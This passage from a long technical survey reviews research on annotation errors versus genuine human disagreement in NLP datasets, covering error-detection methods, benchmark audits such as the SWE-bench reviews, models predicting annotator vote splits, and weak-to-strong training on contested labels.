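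Confident learning, another widely used method, uses a model's predictions on items it wasn't trained on. For each label j, the method computes a threshold tⱼ, the average probability that the model gives j on items annotators labelled j. If an item has a different label but the model gives j a probability of at least tⱼ, the method flags the recorded label as a likely error. For example, if the threshold for "neutral" is 0.7, it flags an item labelled "entailment" to which the model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.75.

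Confident learning works well if every item has one true label. But if three-quarters of people would label an item "neutral" and a quarter would label it "entailment", a model that reproduced human opinion perfectly would give "neutral" a probability of 0.75. Confident learning would then flag the "entailment" label, however good the minority's reasons were.

Training dynamics have the same weakness. The model learns how often a label occurs on similar items, but a label can be rare for several reasons. Whether one careful annotator in ten adopts a reading or one annotator in ten makes a slip, the model learns to give the resulting label a probability of about 0.1.

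### How well they did on VariErr

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had each detector rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and scored the rankings by average precision. For each real error, they calculated the share of labels ranked at or above it that were errors, then averaged those shares. If the only errors are ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 75 per cent. A random ranking scores about 14.7 per cent, the overall error rate (129 of 878 labels).

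| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors among the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5's scores for the explanations | 17.6 | 21.0 |
| Training dynamics (μ) | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4's scores for the explanations | 31.3 | 46.0 |
| Votes of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Votes of the four VariErr annotators | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| Peer judgements of the explanations | 46.5 | 47.0 |
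| VariErr votes, with ties broken by training dynamics | 50.4 | – |

The study didn't test confident learning. Its training-dynamics model was small, and ranking labels by standard deviation scored 22.3, almost the same as ranking them by μ. So neither measure separated errors from variation well.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had an advantage over the training-dynamics model because they could read the annotators' explanations. They gave a probability that each explanation made sense for its label. The results are from 2024, and both models are now several generations old.

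The simple vote count did surprisingly well, partly because the study counts a label as an error only if all its supporters later reject their own explanations for it. Annotators rejected 11.4 per cent of their own explanations. If they did this at random, about 11 per cent of the labels with one supporter would be errors, but only about 1 per cent of those with two. Vote counts would therefore help to predict errors even if minority labels were no worse than popular ones. The 50.4 also benefits from this, because it starts from the same votes.

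The peer judgements are less affected, although a label with more supporters also collects more judgements. Averaging the judgements for each explanation removes that advantage and still gives 42.2. Three linguists did better than 100 crowd workers, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues take this as a sign that a few trained annotators are enough. But the linguists judged explanations while the crowd workers only chose labels, so the gap may come from the explanations.

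When GPT-4 wrongly flagged a label as an error, the item usually had more than one valid label. Of the first 100 labels it flagged, 46 were errors, at most 11 were valid labels from single-answer items, and the other 43 or more were valid labels from items with several valid labels. The detectors based on training dynamics put between about 18 and 30 labels from single-answer items in their first 100. A random selection would contain roughly 30, judging by the average of 1.5 valid labels per item.

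GPT-4 could also score an argument too high. On the item about newspaper preprints, it gave 0.9 to the argument for "contradiction", even though the person who wrote that argument had rejected it.

### Explanations written by language models

A later method, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), replaces the annotators entirely with language models. Four open models from 2024, two Llama and two Qwen, wrote explanations for each possible label of the VariErr items. Each model then scored its own explanations from 0 to 1. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a chosen threshold.

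The prompt allowed the models to decline if they couldn't justify a label, but they hardly ever did. Three of them defended all three labels on essentially every item, and the fourth defended an average of 2.87 per item. A plausible explanation from a language model is therefore almost no evidence that a label is defensible.

A model's score for an explanation depends on what else the model can see. Zuo and colleagues had each model score its explanations one at a time, and then again with all its explanations for the item in view. All four models gave lower scores the second time. The average fell from 0.85 to 0.65 for the larger Llama model and from 0.83 to 0.73 for the larger Qwen model. The VariErr study, which used people instead of models, lacked this comparison. The result shows that competing arguments can lower a judge's score for the same explanation, but scoring many explanations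 at once may also affect a model in ways that it wouldn't affect a person.

The larger Llama model had the best average precision, 26.8, when scored against the errors that VariErr's annotators had identified. It reached this score when given the explanations from all four models, which was the only one of twelve combinations to beat training dynamics. The smaller models scored close to chance. GPT-4's 31.3 isn't directly comparable, because GPT-4 judged explanations that people had written.

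Zuo and colleagues then tested whether removing errors makes the data more useful. They fine-tuned two small models on different versions of the VariErr labels, splitting the probability equally among each item's remaining labels, and compared the predictions with the votes of 100 people on other ChaosNLI items. F1 reflects how often the model picks the right label. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one, so lower is better. The table shows the results for RoBERTa.

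| Training labels | F1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All of the annotators' labels | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Without the errors that annotators identified | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Without the errors that the larger Llama model identified | 0.676 | 0.181 |
| All three labels on every item | 0.331 | 0.119 |

Removing the errors that annotators identified in their own labels made both measures worse, while removing those that the language model identified improved F1. Zuo and colleagues conclude that language models can help clean such data. The result suggests that the model removed unhelpful data, but it doesn't show that the annotators misjudged which of their labels were mistakes.

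The last row shows why. A training set that labels every item one-third "entailment", one-third "neutral" and one-third "contradiction" contains no information about the items, yet it gives the best KL divergence in the table. KL divergence favors labels that are spread out, because almost every ChaosNLI item has a few votes for an unpopular label. Removing a label makes the training data less spread out, so KL divergence can get worse even if the label was an error. The 100 votes also include errors, so a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce some of those errors.

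More recent work has used VariErr for other purposes. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* both train models to explain items as a particular annotator would. This could help show whether an unusual label fits how the annotator usually reads items, but not whether that reading is sound.

### When someone can check the answer

When a model keeps disagreeing with the gold label in NLI, reviewers have only their own reading to go by, but in programming they can run the code and see what it does. For example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits 138 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark. In each task, a model is given a real problem report from an open-source project and has to change the code in response. Hidden tests determine whether the change is correct, so they serve as the gold label.

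OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they found. They concluded that 59.4 per cent of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, even though three experts had approved every task in the benchmark when OpenAI created it in 2024.

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another task, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check for two others, so a model can fix the described fault and still fail.

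Such a case is easier to settle than a dispute over "entailment", because an engineer can show that the tests reject a solution that does everything the description requires. But many of these flaws resemble ambiguity more than ordinary mistakes. A test that requires one function name accepts one valid solution and rejects others, just as a single gold label on the parachute item accepts one defensible answer and rejects others. The remedy is also similar, since the tests need to accept every solution the description allows.

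*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of audit for benchmarks in which a model turns a question into a database query. It has several language models write a query for each question, runs the queries, and compares the results with those of the reference query. If four models each have a 65 per cent chance of being right and make mistakes independently, they will all be wrong only 0.35⁴, or 1.5 per cent, of the time. If their results match one another but not the reference, the reference is probably wrong.

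Models often make the same mistakes, so the real figure is higher. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate which model to trust on which kind of query, and add checks such as whether a "how many" question leads to a query that counts something. On 298 human-checked queries, the system had an F1 of 0.92, where 1 would mean flagging all the errors and nothing else. A simple majority vote among the models alone scored 0.89. Detection seems far more successful here than on VariErr, although the two studies use different measures.

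Researchers disagree about how many reference answers are wrong, even when the answers can be executed. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier audits of two popular query benchmarks, with reported error rates ranging from 7 per cent to more than 50 per cent. The rates differ partly because the audits define errors differently. Some count an ambiguous question as an error, although its reference query may correctly answer one reading of it.

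Argument classification lies between NLI and programming. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether a sentence argued for a position, argued against it or made no argument. For 200 sentences about the minimum wage, they reviewed every case where either of two models gave a different label from the crowd workers.

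| Model | Answers that differed from the label | Annotators were wrong | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 35 | 10 (28.6%) | 4 (11.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 13 (41.9%) | 1 (3.2%) |

GPT-4o did better largely because it more often answered "no argument", which the reviewers accepted if a sentence out of context didn't clearly support either side. Elsewhere in the study, however, Pietroń and colleagues treat a similar answer from GPT-4 as a mistake. Annotators had labelled a sentence giving the cost of decommissioning a nuclear power plant as an argument against nuclear energy, but GPT-4 called it no argument because it only states a fact. Both labels seem defensible without a rule about implied arguments, and Pietroń and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish their rules for borderline sentences. Some of the "annotator errors" in the table may therefore be defensible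 labels that the reviewers disagreed with.

### The bias in reviewing only disagreements

Wrong references are more common where a good model disagrees with them, so it makes sense to look for them there. But nobody will review an item if the model and the reference are wrong in the same way, because they agree.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 of which have a wrong reference answer. Two models each answer 90 of the other 900 incorrectly. On the 100 mislabeled questions, model A gives the same wrong answer as the reference 10 times, while model B, which shares more of the annotators' habits, does so 50 times.

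| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the original references | 82% | 86% |
| Score after reviewing the disagreements | 91% | 91% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 86% |

The worse model scores higher against the original references. Reviewing the disagreements gives the two models equal scores, although A is four points more accurate. In general, the reviewed score equals the true accuracy plus the share of questions on which the model and the reference make the same mistake. Such a review can raise a model's score but never lower it.

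Correcting the labels on the disputed sentences would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5 to 91 per cent, but Pietroń and colleagues call that conclusion premature because they didn't check the 169 sentences on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed. They suspect that shared mistakes are very rare, but if 5 per cent of those agreements were shared mistakes, GPT-4o's true accuracy would be about 87 per cent.

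For the same reason, the share of bad references among a model's failures isn't an error rate for the whole dataset. The flawed tasks in OpenAI's first audit make up about 16 per cent of the full benchmark, and the audit has no figure for the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Some of those may have flaws that make them too easy. A model may also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter it appeared to remember from the software's release notes.

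A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, checked SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 tasks, both for tests that wrongly fail solutions and for tests that wrongly pass them. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and five engineers reviewed each one. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would accept an incomplete solution. An audit of failures alone would tend to miss these tasks, because models pass them.

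OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken, but it didn't review the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth. The LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the entire set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. That figure leaves out tasks whose tests are too lenient, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

A random sample avoids this bias. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen queries from one benchmark by hand and found errors in 34 per cent of the references, including any errors that models would have matched. When a full random audit costs too much, researchers can review the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without telling reviewers which answer came from the model. If a random sample of 100 agreements contains no shared mistakes, the rate of shared mistakes among all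 agreements is probably below 3 per cent. Reviewers of contested items also need a way to record that both answers are defensible, or they will have to count one as an error.

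## Can a model tell which items people would dispute?

Nie and colleagues needed 100 labels per item to discover that the parachute and headphones items divide people so differently. If a model could predict the votes, researchers could find contested items with far fewer labels. Current models' predictions tend to be less confident on items that people dispute, but the vote shares they predict are often far from the real ones.

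### Doubt about the answer, or about the vote

Suppose the premise is that nine people were waiting for the 7.40 bus, which came 25 minutes late. One hypothesis is that a crowd was waiting. A model can predict with high confidence that annotators would split evenly on this, because people differ over whether nine people make a crowd. Another hypothesis is that the bus came at 8.05. Everyone who does the sum will choose "entailment", but a model that is bad at arithmetic may give similar probabilities to "entailment" and "contradiction", even if it correctly predicts that everyone will agree.

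Let θ be the share of annotators who would choose "entailment". For the crowd, the model is certain that θ = 0.5. For the arrival time, it gives even odds to θ = 1 and θ = 0. If the model has to give one probability for "entailment", the best answer is 0.5 in both cases. With θ̄ for the average of θ over the model's beliefs, the uncertainty about a single vote has two parts:

θ̄(1 − θ̄) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

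The left side is 0.25 for both hypotheses. That value comes entirely from disagreement among people (the first term on the right) for the crowd hypothesis, and entirely from the model's uncertainty (the second term) for the arrival time hypothesis.

A model can also be well calibrated against gold labels but bad at predicting how much people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item that splits annotators 60 to 40. A model that chooses the majority label with complete confidence is perfectly calibrated by the usual standard, because its answer matches the gold label, but it fails to predict the 40 per cent of annotators who disagreed.

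### Four ways to get a predicted split

The most direct method is to read the probability that the model gives each label. Unless the model has learned from vote shares, these probabilities describe its own answer, and in 2019 BERT's probabilities matched human opinion poorly. Another method, repeated sampling, is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Sampling estimates the model's probabilities, so it also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

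Researchers can instead ask the model what percentage of annotators would choose each label. This question is at least about people, but a model may predict that everyone will agree on the bus's arrival time without being able to predict which label they will choose. No percentage would express that prediction well. The remaining option is to count the votes of several different models. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the models disagreed more on the texts that divided people.

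Ni and colleagues compared sampling a model's answers with asking it for percentages in 120 matched tests. In 95 per cent of the tests, percentages were better at showing which items people disputed, and in 92.5 per cent they came closer to the real shares of human labels on ordinary items. Sampling usually predicted the majority label better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so a model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split should give the same answer every time.

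### Scoring a predicted split

A common score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares the human distribution p and the predicted distribution q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Terms with a probability of zero count as zero. The score is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no label in common. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that somebody chose, but this score stays finite because the average always gives that label some probability.

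On the parachute item, people split evenly between "entailment" and "neutral". If a model puts all its probability on "entailment", the average of the two distributions is 0.75 for "entailment" and 0.25 for "neutral". The human half of the formula is ½ × (0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25)) ≈ 0.10, and the model's half is ½ × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.21. The divergence is their sum, about 0.31.

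Having few annotators inflates this score, as it does regret. If only three people vote on an evenly divided item, a model that predicts the true 50–50 split still diverges from their votes by about 0.09 on average.

### Does reasoning help?

Ni and colleagues tested whether working through a problem step by step helps a model predict disagreement. They used five sets of yes-or-no judgements about whether a post is hate speech, which of two chatbot responses is more helpful, and whether a Reddit comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. Some were from the DeepSeek-R1 family, trained to reason at length on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics. The others were conventional chat models built on the same base models, and these answered either immediately or after writing out some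 reasoning.

For each set, the researchers drew 1,000 items at random and up to 200 heavily disputed ones, where the minority had at least a third of the votes. On the random items, they correlated the human variance p(1 − p) with the variance implied by the model's percentage. On the disputed items, they measured the average gap between the predicted and actual shares. The table averages their results over the five sets, for prompts without worked examples. DeBERTa is a small model they trained on thousands of human vote shares.

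| Method | Correlation with human disagreement, random items | Gap in shares, disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, immediate answer | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Chat models, written reasoning | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 models | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeBERTa, trained on human votes | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Answering "50 per cent" every time | None | At most 0.17 |

The last row follows from how the researchers chose the disputed items. Every share lies between one third and two thirds, so a constant answer of 50 per cent is never off by more than 17 percentage points. The language models did worse than this on average, so they often predicted a clear majority, sometimes for the wrong side, where people were nearly evenly split. However, a constant answer would be useless on ordinary items, and the models weren't told that these items were disputed.

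A small gap on these items therefore doesn't show that a method can identify which items people dispute. ModernBERT, another small trained model, had the smallest gap in the study, 0.09, on the chatbot responses, but its correlation with human disagreement on the random chatbot items was only 0.003. It had probably learned to predict a nearly even split for almost every item.

Written reasoning usually helped the chat models. On the disputed items, however, the R1 models came closer to the human shares than the chat models did in only 18 per cent of 50 matched comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read a sample of 40 items on which R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85 per cent of them, R1's reasoning rested on the assumption that everybody would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model's took account of how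 people's backgrounds differ. This fits their suggestion that the weakness comes from training on problems with one right answer, though they didn't test it directly. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Hesitation over emotions

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at how models' own answers vary. They asked four language models to list the emotions expressed in each of 2,000 Reddit comments, choosing from 28 options. Each model labelled each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. They compared the resulting distribution with the labels of three to five people. They also ranked the comments by the entropy of their labels and measured how well the models' ranking matched the human one, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

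| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Rank correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on this kind of data | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The models tended to be less certain where people disagreed, but the relationship was weak. Missed disputes also explain only part of the divergence. On comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the four language models still had average divergences between 0.31 and 0.56, so they often chose an emotion that no annotator had. RoBERTa scored 0.10 on those comments. Its advantage may be slightly inflated, because it had trained on the same corpus and may have seen some of the test comments.

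Raising the temperature made the distributions more similar but didn't always help identify disputed items. GPT-5.4-mini's divergence fell from 0.575 to 0.554 between the lowest and highest temperatures, while its rank correlation barely changed, from 0.216 to 0.209. Inoshita and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low divergence to cautious answers, including too many "neutral" labels, which avoid large errors without following human opinion more closely.

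Performance also depended on the emotion. For gratitude, which people often express with an obvious word such as "thanks", the models' rates correlated with the human rates at 0.63 to 0.76. For realisation, which a reader usually has to infer, the correlation was 0.06 to 0.18.

The researchers then tried to correct the distributions. For each emotion, they fitted a curve that converts the model's rate into a human rate without changing the order of the comments. The correction reduced the divergence by 12 to 14 per cent for three of the models and increased it for Qwen3-8B. Every corrected model's divergence was still much higher than RoBERTa's.

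### When a model can answer "hard to say"

Newer and larger models show a similar pattern on legal texts. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three annotators with legal training answer 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. One question was whether the opinion follows the text of the law or the purpose behind it. Annotators could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered the same questions.

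All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers. The models also matched individual annotators less often on questions where the annotators tended to disagree with each other. On whether an opinion favours formal or substantive equality, pairs of annotators agreed 51 per cent of the time, and the models matched individual annotators 48 per cent of the time. On the five questions where annotators agreed most, both figures were above 75 per cent.

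This may partly reflect agreement with the annotators. With three options, three different answers must include one "hard to say", so at least a third of the human answers to those questions were also abstentions. Zheng and colleagues instructed the models to choose "hard to say" only for opinions with balanced evidence or none worth using. People and models could both abstain on an opinion that barely touches on equality, even without a real dispute between two readings. This may not matter much for choosing which opinions an expert should reread. But "hard to say" doesn't show whether people would split 50–50 or 80–20, and they didn't ask the models to predict the split.

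### Thirty-two models and a few people

If one model's answers vary in the wrong way, a large panel of models might do better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models each choose one label for 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. They compared the panel's vote shares with those of the 100 annotators, using the squared distance Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)².

They then converted this distance into a number of people. If m randomly chosen annotators label an item, the squared distance between their vote shares and the full human shares is on average

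(1 − Σ pᵢ²) / m

For the parachute item, m people would be off by 0.5/m, so five people would be off by 0.10. The panel is equivalent to m people if its average error equals theirs.

| Part of ChaosNLI | People matched by 32 models | Projected limit with more models |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| SNLI | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Abductive | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Adding models to the panel hardly helps because they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same items, and averaging can't remove a shared error. A general preference for certain labels explains at most 11 per cent of the panel's error. The rest varies from item to item, so a fixed correction, such as reducing every "neutral" share by the same amount, would help little.

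The choice of models matters more than their number. Li and colleagues found that in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes could make the majority label slightly more accurate and bring the panel's vote shares closer to the human ones.

### Training on the votes

Models do better when they learn from people's disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams predicted the distribution of human labels for each item. A simple baseline gave every item the most common distribution in the training data.

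| Task | Distance measure | Best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.98 | 3.23 |
| NLI, using VariErr | Manhattan | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For a yes-or-no label, it counts the same gap twice, so halving it gives an average error of about 21 percentage points for the best irony system, compared with 26 for the baseline.

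The gains on paraphrase and NLI are much larger, but they may not carry over to new annotators. The same four people labelled every item in each of those datasets, and every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. The three systems ranked highest overall predicted each person's answer and then combined the answers, so they could learn that a particular annotator favours a particular label. On paraphrase and NLI, they also used the annotators' written explanations, and an explanation can reveal the label it supports. A team that instead used explanations written by a language model scored 0.31 on NLI, a statistical tie for first place.

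### Finding disputes and matching shares

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, separately measures two abilities that a single distance score combines. Kohli trained DeBERTa on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others. KL divergence measured how well the model predicted the label shares, and the correlation between the model's entropy and the human entropy measured how well it could tell which items people dispute.

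One version learned from majority labels, and another from the share of the 100 annotators who chose each label. A third used label smoothing, which takes some probability from the majority label and spreads it equally over all the labels. Smoothing requires no extra annotation, but it makes every training item look equally uncertain.

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence (lower is better) | Correlation of entropies |
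|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Majority label, 20% spread equally | 0.764 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Shares of 100 annotators | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence without making the model any better at finding disputed items. As in Zuo and colleagues' tests, KL divergence improved when the probability was spread out. The model needed real votes to learn which items should get lower confidence. Real votes kept their advantage when Kohli trained on 80 annotators' votes and tested against the other 20, with a correlation of 0.58 compared with about 0.42 for the alternatives.

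The two abilities also need different amounts of data. With three annotators per item, the model gained 81 per cent of the available improvement in KL divergence but only 51 per cent of the improvement in correlation. With 20 annotators, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by identifying which items people dispute but getting the share of people on each side wrong. If 20 per cent of people call a post hateful and the model predicts 80 per cent, it has the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority wrong. Models can therefore be uncertain about roughly the right items, as they were with the emotions and the legal opinions, and still be poor substitutes for a vote.

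A model's uncertainty is enough for choosing which items people should review. If it rises roughly in line with human disagreement, the correlation between the two approximates how much of the possible benefit a reviewer gets by starting with the items the model is least certain about. Kohli's correlation of 0.64 would give nearly two-thirds of the benefit of a perfect ranking. The untrained models' correlation of 0.2 on emotions would give about a fifth, only modestly better than picking items at random. The ranking will also miss disputes on which the model is confident.

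The predicted shares aren't good enough to replace human label distributions, either as soft labels or for calculating regret. A mistaken share could make a defensible answer look like an error, and a panel of models would repeat any mistakes the models have in common. On the ChaosNLI items, asking four people would have come closer to the votes of 100 people than asking all 32 models.

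## What does a strong model learn from weak labels on contested items?

Models predict people's votes poorly, but researchers still use them to label training data for other models because their labels are cheap. On a contested item, a weak model's label may be a mistake or one of several defensible answers, and the strong model trains on it either way. The usual score for these experiments counts matches with the gold label, so a copied mistake and a different defensible answer both count as wrong.

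### The experiment and its score

Burns and colleagues compare each strong student with its weak supervisor and with a ceiling, which is the accuracy of a copy of the same large model fine-tuned on gold labels. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A student that is no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. If the supervisor's accuracy is 70 per cent, the student's is 80 and the ceiling is 90, PGR is 0.5.

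The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40 per cent when supervisor and student were closer in size. In predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

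A student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already given it most of what the task requires, and the weak labels mainly indicate which task to do. But it also copies some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of items and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the student must be repeating its errors on at least 10 per cent of items. Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors. Stopping training when accuracy on gold labels peaked would have raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, so some of the later training taught students their supervisors' mistakes.

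To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues tried a training target that mixes the weak label with the student's own answer. For a yes-or-no item, the target is

(1 − α)w + αh

where w is the weak model's probability of "yes". The value of h is 1 if the student's own probability of "yes" is in the upper half of the current batch of items, and 0 otherwise. The weight α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80.

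On an ambiguous item, the same target makes the student more certain than people are. Suppose people are evenly split, the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the student leans slightly towards "yes". The target becomes 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875, so training amplifies the student's slight lean towards an answer that half of people reject. Accuracy against a single gold label wouldn't reveal this.

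### The same error rate, different errors

Whether a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on whether those errors are systematic or random. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on a larger model's internal features for science questions. The weak classifiers used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. It ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by flipping gold labels at random, and a student trained on these became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a weak classifier's labels, the student averaged out the flips but kept the classifier's systematic errors, so its accuracy returned to roughly that of the classifier.

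Suppose the correct label for 100 similar sentence pairs is "neutral", and random flips change 30 of them to "entailment". A strong model that can't tell which 30 were flipped does best by giving "neutral" a probability of 0.7 on every pair, so it answers all 100 correctly. Now suppose the 30 wrong labels come from a weak model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words, as in the Salisbury item. Shared words are easy to detect, so the strong model can learn to repeat all 30 mistakes while answering "neutral" on the other 70 pairs.

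In a larger experiment, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each language dataset, all with the weak model's error rate.

| Items with wrong labels | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model got wrong | The student often improved at first, then learned the errors |
| Random items | The student often kept improving |
| The longest items | The student learned the errors much faster |
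| The shortest items | – |
| Those the ceiling model was least confident about | – |
| Those the ceiling model got right most confidently | – |

They describe how training progresses for only the first three patterns. They plot PGR for all six on each dataset, but don't give a number for each pattern, and conclude that PGR "can vary wildly" at the same error rate.

The flips on low-confidence items come closest to a test of contested labels, and there is reason to expect them to do little harm. If the ceiling model's confidence is well calibrated, then on items where it gives each answer a probability of about 0.5, the answer it slightly prefers matches the gold label about half the time. Flipping every label leaves that rate at about half, so a student receives much the same evidence as before. On items where the model is 90 per cent confident, the same flips would reduce the matches from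 90 per cent to 10.

But the experiment isn't a clean test of this. To match a supervisor that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the researchers had to flip the labels on the 30 per cent of items with the lowest confidence, and many of those items probably weren't evenly balanced. Low-confidence items include difficult ones as well as ambiguous ones, and flipping the label on a difficult item replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

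Burns and colleagues also made copying as easy as possible by writing the weak label into the text of each item. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the mixed target. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behaviour well, which would make human supervisors easier to imitate than the small models used as supervisors today. A strong model trained on human labels could then easily pick up habits that annotators share, like ignoring "said the report" at the end of a hypothesis.

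### Dissenting annotators and random flips

The errors in those experiments came from weak models or artificial rules. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, used real disagreement between people. Their dataset contains 3,224 answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, and up to six annotators judged whether each answer was faithful to its document. The researchers replaced 15 per cent of the final labels in three ways. They flipped labels at random, substituted dissenting labels from one or more chosen annotators, or substituted dissenting labels picked at random from all annotators. The table shows how Mistral 7B performed on clean test labels after fine-tuning on each set.

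| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |
| Chosen annotators' dissenting labels | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Randomly picked dissenting labels | 0.632 | 0.684 |

The paper claims in its introduction that item-dependent noise, unlike random noise, significantly hinders detection. In its results section, it reports no significant difference between the two kinds of noise in training, which fits the table better. F1 falls by about the same amount in all three cases. Accuracy falls only with the dissenting labels, but gaps of three to five points on part of a small dataset are weak evidence.

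Chen and colleagues also changed the test labels instead of the detectors, which gives a clearer result. Suppose a detector agrees with the original label on a share s of the changed items. Changing 15 per cent of the labels then shifts its measured accuracy by 0.15(1 − 2s). Three of the detectors prompt a language model for a yes-or-no verdict, and their average accuracies give a rough estimate of s.

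| Test labels | Average accuracy | Implied agreement with the original label on changed items |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.735 | – |
| Random flips | 0.656 | 76% |
| Chosen annotators' dissenting labels | 0.713 | 57% |
| Randomly picked dissenting labels | 0.687 | 66% |

The detectors agreed with the final label about as often on randomly chosen items as on the whole set, but clearly less often on items where an annotator had dissented. Chen and colleagues suspect that these are hard cases on which a detector's errors go both ways and partly cancel out. In ChaosNLI, too, models departed from the gold label most often on the items that divided people. Wrong or arbitrary gold labels on contested items can therefore make an accuracy score less meaningful without visibly changing it much.

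### How disputed items distort the score

PGR has this problem too, because all three of its accuracies depend on the gold labels. For example, a yes-or-no test might have 800 clear items and 200 on which people are evenly divided. The table shows how many gold labels each model matches.

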